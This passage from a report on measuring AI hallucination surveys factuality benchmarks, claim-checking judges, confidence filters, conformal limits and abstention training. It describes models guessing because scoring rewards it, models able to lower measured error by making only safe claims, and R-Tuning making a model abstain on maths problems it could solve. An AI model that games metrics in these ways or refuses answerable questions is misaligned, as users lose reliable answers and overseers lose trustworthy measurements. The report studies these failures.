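The newer model gave 39 fewer correct answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones. The two models may differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate how abstaining affects the number of correct answers. But it does show that a model can avoid many errors with almost no loss of accuracy.

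The effect of extra reasoning is less consistent. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning can also produce more wrong guesses. In the March results, moving GPT-5.2 from medium effort to its highest setting raised accuracy from 38% to 44%, but wrong answers rose from 38% to 45% of all questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, wrong answers fell from 42% to 33% between its non-reasoning and maximum settings, while accuracy barely changed.

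### Scores since November 2025

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announced the first results with the finding that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The top net score has risen quickly since then:

| Date | Highest net score | Accuracy | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
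| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | 65% | 22% | about 63% |
| Early December 2026, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

The leading model's error rate has fallen by more than half, but its hallucination rate is no lower than it was at the start. These models improved mostly by recalling more facts, which left fewer questions to guess on. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the last row probably understates the progress. Over the same period, other models have become much more likely to abstain rather than guess. The lowest hallucination rate at launch was Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26%, compared with Carbon's 4%.

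Differences of two or three points mean little because the grader has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June, and its *AA-Omniscience* results from August show 43. The company replaced the grading model between those dates, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the update raised scores slightly. Gemini 3 Pro went from 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* to 16 in March, possibly for a similar reason.

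The Fable scores also come from a combination of models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 with a fallback that sends safety-flagged questions to a Claude Opus model, and the Fable 5.2 results carry the same "default fallback" label.

The March results listed Claude 4.1 Opus with a hallucination rate of 0%, although its rate at launch was 48%. The zero was almost certainly a missing value, because the data behind the chart had no entry for the model.

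### Questions that have no answer

AA-Omniscience contains only questions with a known answer. Another kind of test uses questions that nobody could answer, so it needs no answer key. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any concept that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A model that describes one of the remaining concepts is almost always confabulating. A web search later suggested that 4.6% of the concepts in a checked sample might exist, but removing these did not change the findings.

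The wording of the question made a large difference. When Jung and Gonen asked six small open-weight models what a concept meant, the models failed to abstain 33.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.2% when asked whether the concept existed. The models also varied widely. Across all questions, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%, though Llama also declined more questions about real concepts.

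These models are small and older, so their averages are weak evidence about the best current assistants. But wording had an even larger effect on a more recent model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. On a subset of invented terms, it failed to abstain on 41.6% of questions about meaning but only 6.3% of questions about existence. In many cases, the model could apparently recognise that a term was invented but still answered a question that assumed it was real. A system might avoid some of these errors by first checking whether a term exists, but it might also reject obscure real terms.

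Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those on common ones. This makes questions about invented concepts a reasonable stand-in for questions about obscure facts, where reliable answer keys are hard to find.

An abstention can also contain confabulation. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found that 11 of them contained false information about something else. A model might correctly abstain when asked about one event, but then describe a related event that never happened. A test that gives each response a single label misses these errors.

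AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. Its 20 datasets include questions that leave out necessary information, such as "How old was she when she won?" when the user hasn't said who "she" is. Its F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are justified.

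Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page gives average scores from 0.49 to 0.81 for 23 systems, but it identifies the systems only by code, so readers can't use the scores to compare current models. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model that refused every question would have an F1 score of 0.67 if half of the questions were unanswerable.

Jung and Gonen cite AbstentionBench's 2025 finding that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. The reasoning models they tested also did badly, but letting one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, reason more reduced how often it made up meanings for invented terms from 55% to 41%. Together with the contrasting results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, this suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model to reason, and that AbstentionBench's finding may not hold for newer models.

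### Question selection, answer keys and leaks

As with Mazur's leaderboard, the designers of these tests look for questions that models get wrong, so a user asking everyday questions would probably see far fewer wrong answers than the 12% that Fable 5.2 gives on AA-Omniscience. Choosing questions because one model got them wrong can also distort comparisons by putting that model at a disadvantage. GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording might favor models from the same family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

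Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 2% of the key's answers were wrong, a model that knew every true answer would have 98% accuracy, and the grader would mark the other 2% as errors. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because every response not marked correct would be marked wrong rather than as an abstention. Such mistakes could already account for 2 of Fable 5.2's 12 percentage points of error.

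The grading rules also add some noise. The original instructions count "1.5" as wrong when the answer key gives version 1.5.0 of a software library, so an incomplete answer is treated as a hallucination. In another example, they let an error pass by accepting 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73 metres, even though the rules require numbers to match to the last significant figure.

Contamination occurs when test questions and answers enter a model's training data. Publishing questions makes this more likely, which is a particular concern for SimpleQA because it is entirely public. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private sets. When version 1.1 launched, the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points. This shows that the two sets are about equally difficult, but it couldn't reveal much contamination because the public set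 was new. If models later do better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest contamination.

A developer could also train a model heavily on the kinds of sources the questions come from. This would add to the model's knowledge of the subjects those sources cover, but its score would overstate its knowledge of other subjects.

### Answering without search

Most large assistants can now search the web, so a closed-book error rate doesn't describe the product people use. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial assistants abstain on invented concepts, probably because it found no matches. They expect search to help less with rare concepts, for which it may return a few confusing results, and in languages with less material online. Privacy or security concerns also prevent some organisations from allowing searches, including some in health care and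 national security, where errors can do serious harm.

Jackson and colleagues argue that memory still matters when search is available, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model asked about "MCP" may search for "Multi Client Persistence" if it doesn't recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Restraint matters too, because an assistant that decides for itself when to search has to notice when it doesn't know the answer. A closed-book hallucination rate gives only a rough indication of how often it would fail to notice, because a model that guesses when it can't search, as in these tests, might look the answer up when it can.

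## Claim-by-claim checks of long answers

When an assistant explains a medical guideline from memory, it may make fifty factual statements, with no supplied document or short correct answer to check them against. An evaluator can still split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, but must then search for evidence on each one.

### Splitting, searching and labelling

Sewon Min and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 with FActScore, which checks model-written biographies against Wikipedia and reports the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released in 2024 with a set of questions called LongFact, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

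In SAFE, as *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model rewrites the answer as claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. The search tool returns only short snippets of each page, so SAFE can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deep inside a PDF, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

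Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and a model can raise it by writing less. Suppose one model writes 10 claims, all supported, and another writes 60, of which 57 are supported. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 95%, even though the second provides almost six times as many supported facts. The paper that introduced SAFE therefore combines precision with recall, defined as the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, up to a maximum of 100%. If K is 50, the short answer has a recall of 20%, and the harmonic mean of its precision and recall is 33%. The long answer scores 97%. This removes the advantage of short answers, but the score is a poor guide to whether a model has reached zero unsupported claims, because the long answer scores 97% with three of them.

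### HalluHard

Models do well on these tests when the subject is well documented online. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact even without search. Search helps weaker models more. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models on LongFact and FActScore prompts. Its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows rates from 0.6% to 5.7% for five of those models.

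HalluHard is meant to stay difficult even for models that can use search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and writes follow-up questions until the conversation has three answers. The prompts require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

The judge, which runs on GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source and can read its full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions should have answers that don't change over time.

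Code rarely comes with citations, so for coding questions the judge reads the whole response and looks for software that doesn't exist. If the code calls `pandas.read_jsonl`, which doesn't exist, the whole response counts as a hallucination.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding (per response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
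| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |

These results date from February 2026, and all three developers have since released newer models.

On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, 51.6% of its claims went beyond what the cited source supported, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs directly from search results, and that GPT cited more research papers while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

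A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited page does not support it, and the judge never examines claims without a citation, so the rates are not shares of false statements. This strictness and the obscure subject matter help explain why GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard when its family had about 1% on LongFact. A source that doesn't support the claim is still a failure for a user who relies on citations, and it would violate reading (c) of the zero target.

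To check the judge, two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from ten research answers, which took them around ten hours. The judge agreed with them on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge is accurate enough to show that a rate of unsupported claims is nearer 30% than 5%, but it disagrees with the students too often to confirm a rate near zero.

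Fan and colleagues sample up to five claims from each answer to limit the advantage of short answers. This gives long and short answers similar weight, but a model could still lower its rate of unsupported claims by making only safe ones. Sampling also hides the effect of length on the number of errors. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same rate at low and high reasoning effort (46.2% and 44.8%), but the judge extracted 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, so the number of unsupported claims rose from about 547 to 651.

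In the three subjects with citations, the rate tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell, probably because follow-up questions were narrower, such as a request to fix one function.

### Prompts that resemble real use

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, so its rates don't tell us how often an assistant confabulates in ordinary use. Developers can get closer by sampling their own traffic. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results for GPT-5 and earlier models:

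| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The number of correct claims shows that gpt-5-thinking did not achieve its lower rate simply by writing much less than o3.

In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested the model on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time, and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error.

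The same comparison found factual errors in 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 7.3% of its responses. In the earlier chart, its rate per claim was four times higher and its rate per response was about a third lower. At least one of the prompts, the grader, the model version or the way the grader divided answers into claims must have changed. A target of "under 1% of claims" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the test.

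OpenAI has since reported results on harder prompts in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It used anonymised conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in production. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the same test.

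Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a known problem has gone away, but comparisons based on them favour new models because older ones failed on those conversations. Users also flag only the errors they notice, which probably excludes many of the most convincing ones.

Relative improvements are even less useful for judging how close a model is to zero hallucinations. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. This would be true whether the rate fell from 20% to 9.5% or from 0.2% to 0.095%.

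The most quoted recent hallucination figure probably doesn't measure factual errors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The figures appear among the alignment results, and their ratio matches the announcement's claim that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI briefly changed Astra's figure to 2% after launch and then restored it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card did not give the number of test items.

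### From claims to whole answers

If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1% and n = 50, this gives 39.5%, which the earlier example rounded to 40%.

However, errors are not independent. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one unsupported claim followed another in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the factor was 1.71. About 50% of that model's claims were unsupported when they followed an unsupported claim, compared with about 29% when they followed a supported one.

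A difficult topic could produce the same pattern without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti found that the effect remained when he looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, since one part of an answer can be harder than another. He got better evidence from an intervention in which he used a stronger model to adjust the tested model's token probabilities after an error. The adjustment lowered the probabilities of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping their average disagreement the same. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models.

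The paper's title, which suggests that larger models are less reliable, is accurate only about how quickly their answers get worse. On one set of questions, Chakrabarti's estimates imply that the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 11% to about 28%, a much larger relative increase, but stayed far below the smaller model's throughout.

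We can estimate how dependence affects the 50-claim example by assuming that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous claim was wrong. The average rate stays at 1% of claims:

| Chance that a claim is wrong if the previous one was | Answers with at least one error | Errors per affected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 39.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.7% (Chakrabarti's largest factor) | 39.3% | 1.3 |
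| 50% | 22.8% | 2.2 |

At low error rates, a factor of 1.7 makes almost no difference. Much stronger dependence between errors would concentrate the same number of them in fewer answers. It would not make an answer that starts without errors more likely to stay that way, because the chance of a first error does not depend on what happens after it.

OpenAI's two error rates for gpt-5-thinking may have been so close partly because errors were clustered in a small share of responses. The model got 4.5% of claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. Responses averaged 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in total, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have at least one. The share with a major error could be much lower because errors were clustered or because most were minor, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

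### Checks that use no reference

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, and some claims have no accessible source. Other methods check the model's own output for signs of confabulation.

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks an answer by sampling several more answers to the same prompt. It compares each sentence of the original with every new sample and averages the results into an inconsistency score. The score is high if, for example, the original gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July and the new samples give 15 June and 1 January, and low if all the samples agree. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities.

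Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed to detect arbitrary errors, measures variation in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to a question.
2. Group answers that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group from its share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, across the groups.

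If six of ten samples answer the sotorasib question with KRAS G12C and four with KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0.67. It is zero if all ten give the same answer, even a wrong one. To check a long answer, Farquhar and colleagues split it into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

Both methods therefore depend on errors being less stable than correct answers. Ganesh and colleagues tested how often this holds by running 16 models on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They varied the prompt without changing the question, for example by reordering the options. For each question, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer, and treated anything below 0.8 as sensitive to the prompt. A model that picks one option on nine prompts out of ten and another on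 the tenth has a self-consistency of 0.82, just above the threshold. If it picks one option on eight prompts and another on the remaining two, its self-consistency is 0.68, which counts as sensitive.

Most of this variation did not show up in overall accuracy. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, varied in accuracy by less than half a percentage point between prompts but changed its answers to 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, models were much more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

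Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors mainly identify inconsistency, not incorrectness. Such detectors will miss stable errors like the tetracycline answer, and may flag correct answers that vary. Ganesh and colleagues consider flagging these correct answers reasonable, because an answer that depends on the order of the options could easily have been wrong, but it still counts as a false alarm in any test of accuracy. The finding is less damaging to semantic entropy than it sounds, since Farquhar and colleagues never meant the method to catch consistent errors, but it is a serious problem for anyone who treats a low score as proof that a claim is true.

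The models in this study were mostly small and old, and the researchers took each model's choice from its token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. Chakrabarti found a related weakness in written answers. In all four Qwen3 models tested, average semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Once a false statement is in the text, the model can continue from it consistently, so a filter based on semantic entropy may catch the first error in a run and miss several that follow.

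## Experiments on abstention and its cost in helpfulness

When a system flags a claim as doubtful, withholding it spares the user an error if the claim is false but loses a correct answer if it is true. How often the system should withhold such claims depends on how much worse an error is than no answer, and most tests of language models give the two the same score.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right.

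1. Abstaining always scores 0.
2. Guessing scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is p.
3. Since p is never negative, guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above 0.

If a benchmark counts only correct answers, a model that guesses 365 birthdays it doesn't know will gain about one point, make about 364 errors, and outrank a model that declines all 365. This is true however the model works, and Kalai and colleagues point out that it applies equally to a system whose web search has found nothing useful. They also found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

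Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions: answer only if you are more than t sure, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalties of 1 and 3 discussed earlier therefore correspond to targets of 50% and 75%, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. For 75%, the 2025 preprint prints 2, which would correspond to a target of about 67%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, use the correct figure.

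### Two models on SimpleQA

In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The scores below are points per 100 questions at three different penalties:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Score, penalty 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
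| Score, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, o4-mini scores two points higher. GPT-5-thinking-mini has two fewer correct answers but 49 fewer errors, so it scores higher at any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04. At penalties of 1 and 3, always abstaining would score higher than either model. Even GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong more often than right when it answered, so it should have abstained more on these unusually hard questions.

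The 2026 paper repeated the comparison and added a test in which both models were told to make their best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Guessing added almost ten errors for each additional correct answer, so most of the original abstentions were justified. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2% under the same instruction. This suggests that o4-mini led in the ordinary test because it guessed more often.

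Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple form of abstention on four frontier models from late 2025 or earlier. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the published scores at penalties of 0 and 1. The last column divides correct answers lost by errors avoided, which gives the penalty above which the check is worthwhile:

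| Model | Correct | Wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the four models' errors, but a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it for all four. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it selected the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they still answered too often.

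### What a zero error rate costs in coverage

A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every level of caution. The evaluator releases only the answers whose confidence is above some threshold, then plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Coverage down to this level | Selective risk |
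|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 60% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 80% | 11.6% |
| 40% | 200 | 120 | 100% | 21.3% |

This model is perfectly calibrated, but three of its most confident answers are wrong, so it can avoid all errors only by abstaining on every question and withholding all 787 correct answers. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could give all 787 and make no errors.

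Researchers often measure this separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Terven and colleagues filtered answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, using a calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.779. At a threshold of 65%, the filter released answers to 40.2% of 2,000 trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. At a threshold of 85%, it released only two answers, both correct. At the same threshold, a trained selector with an AUROC of 0.852 released answers to 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong.

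### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that gives a mathematical limit on the error rate. One version works as follows:

1. Collect n questions with known answers, and record the model's answer and confidence for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers the system would release. Call this number k.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no greater than the chosen limit, α.

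The probability that the system releases a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. The extra 1 allows for a possible error on that question. With 999 questions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through at most nine errors. The same procedure can remove doubtful claims from a long answer, which then counts as wrong if any remaining claim is false.

The formula can't give a limit below 1/(n + 1), even if k is zero, so a guarantee of at most one error in ten thousand questions needs at least 9,999 test questions. A limit of exactly zero forces the system to abstain on everything. Conformal methods can therefore support reading (b) of the zero target, but they can't deliver reading (a) if the system answers any questions.

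As Terven and colleagues note, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all questions asked, not as a share of those answered (the selective risk), so a system that answered only 2% of questions and got half of those wrong would still meet a 1% limit. The limit also applies only on average, so errors could be much more common on obscure subjects than on familiar ones.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the test questions and the new question are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption, but it can fail if users start asking about different subjects or if the facts change. Terven and colleagues tested a change of dataset on a selector with an ordinary calibrated threshold, which has no conformal guarantee. They calibrated it on one trivia dataset and applied it to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches,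 and its selective risk rose from 14.5% to 43.0%.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also penalize errors during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models by reinforcement learning on factual questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1. For each question, the method samples several responses and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If abstentions also scored −1, a group of only abstentions and wrong answers would have no above-average response to reinforce. Scoring abstentions at 0 lets the method reinforce them when every attempted answer is wrong. When a group also contained a correct answer, abstentions became rarer during training.

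These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark called CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 lowers correct answers by 1.1 points and errors by 7.5 points. Raising it again to 0.5 lowers correct answers by 6.1 points and errors by only 3.6. At first, the model declines mostly questions it would have got wrong, but once those run out, it declines more that it would have got right.

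The gains partly carried over to other tests. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, the trained model gave wrong answers to 15.9% of questions instead of 73.0%. But it answered only 15.0% correctly, so more than half of its definite answers were still wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it appears unable to answer. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model solved 83.0% before R-Tuning. Afterward, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6%, so teaching a model to abstain does not have to make it overcautious on subjects it knows well, though some training methods carry that risk.

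The main TruthRL comparison left out a cheaper alternative, which is to leave the model unchanged and filter its answers by calibrated confidence. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning and with their trained selector. Their scoring rule is the confidence target in rescaled form, with 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The results for trivia questions average the thresholds of 65% and 85%:

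| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Calibrated confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but on average it did no better than the simple filter. Changing the training recipe had no consistent effect across three runs of each variant. One difficulty arises when every sampled response to a question is an answer rather than an abstention. A stricter threshold then lowers all their scores by the same amount, so their relative scores don't change and the model learns nothing about the threshold from them.

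This does not show that reinforcement learning is the wrong approach, because the reinforcement-learning runs used 504 questions while the selector used 2,000, and TruthRL used a different grader and training setup. Exact matching also overstated the errors. In a review of 150 responses, a person working with ChatGPT judged 40 of those marked wrong to be correct. On NQ-Open, every method scored lower than a policy of always abstaining.

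Most of these methods need correct answers for training or calibration. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used only the model's own token probabilities. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer on the rest. In tests on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they detected no difference in error rates between this method and a version trained with correct answers, though the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a modest difference.

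They report about seven useful corrections for every abstention wasted on a correct answer. That ratio can't describe the strict settings behind their main results. Training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's selective risk from 44.5% to 16.4%, with the trained model answering 38% of questions. If the original model answered everything, training removed about 38 errors and 24 correct answers per 100 questions, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The same calculation gives ratios between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 for the other five models, so the figure of seven presumably comes from a more lenient threshold.

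The method can't detect errors that the model makes confidently. Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all test questions got wrong answers that were too confident for the method to flag. Training a model to repeat its confident answers may reinforce these errors.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Confidence targets work only if models adjust their behaviour to them. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated the target in the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

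Raising the target in the rule from 50% to 90% had little effect on abstention. It lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it. The models also made inconsistent decisions on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model, such as abstaining at one target but answering at a stricter one. A model that compared a fixed estimate of its chances of being correct with the target would never do this.

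The models might have had poor estimates of their own accuracy, so Moon also supplied the estimate. A prompt showed the model its own answer, the probability that it was correct, and the target, then asked whether to answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means using it perfectly.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to follow targets of 50% and 90%, then tested it on other targets. It answered 17% of questions at a target of 30%, but 31% at the stricter target of 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered between 93% and 94%. A second version, trained on four targets, answered fewer questions as the target rose, but adding the same sentence again made it answer almost all of them.

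Larger models may do better. The four frontier models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the target rose, though not enough to score above zero at strict targets. Eight other open models in Moon's study, with up to 32 billion parameters, barely responded to the target once the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing the penalty for errors, since the model may only be reacting to the wording. Applying the threshold outside the model avoids this problem because software can compare two numbers reliably. But the confidence score still has to be accurate. Moon calibrated such a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects. At a target of 75%, it scored worse than always abstaining.

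### Signals inside the model

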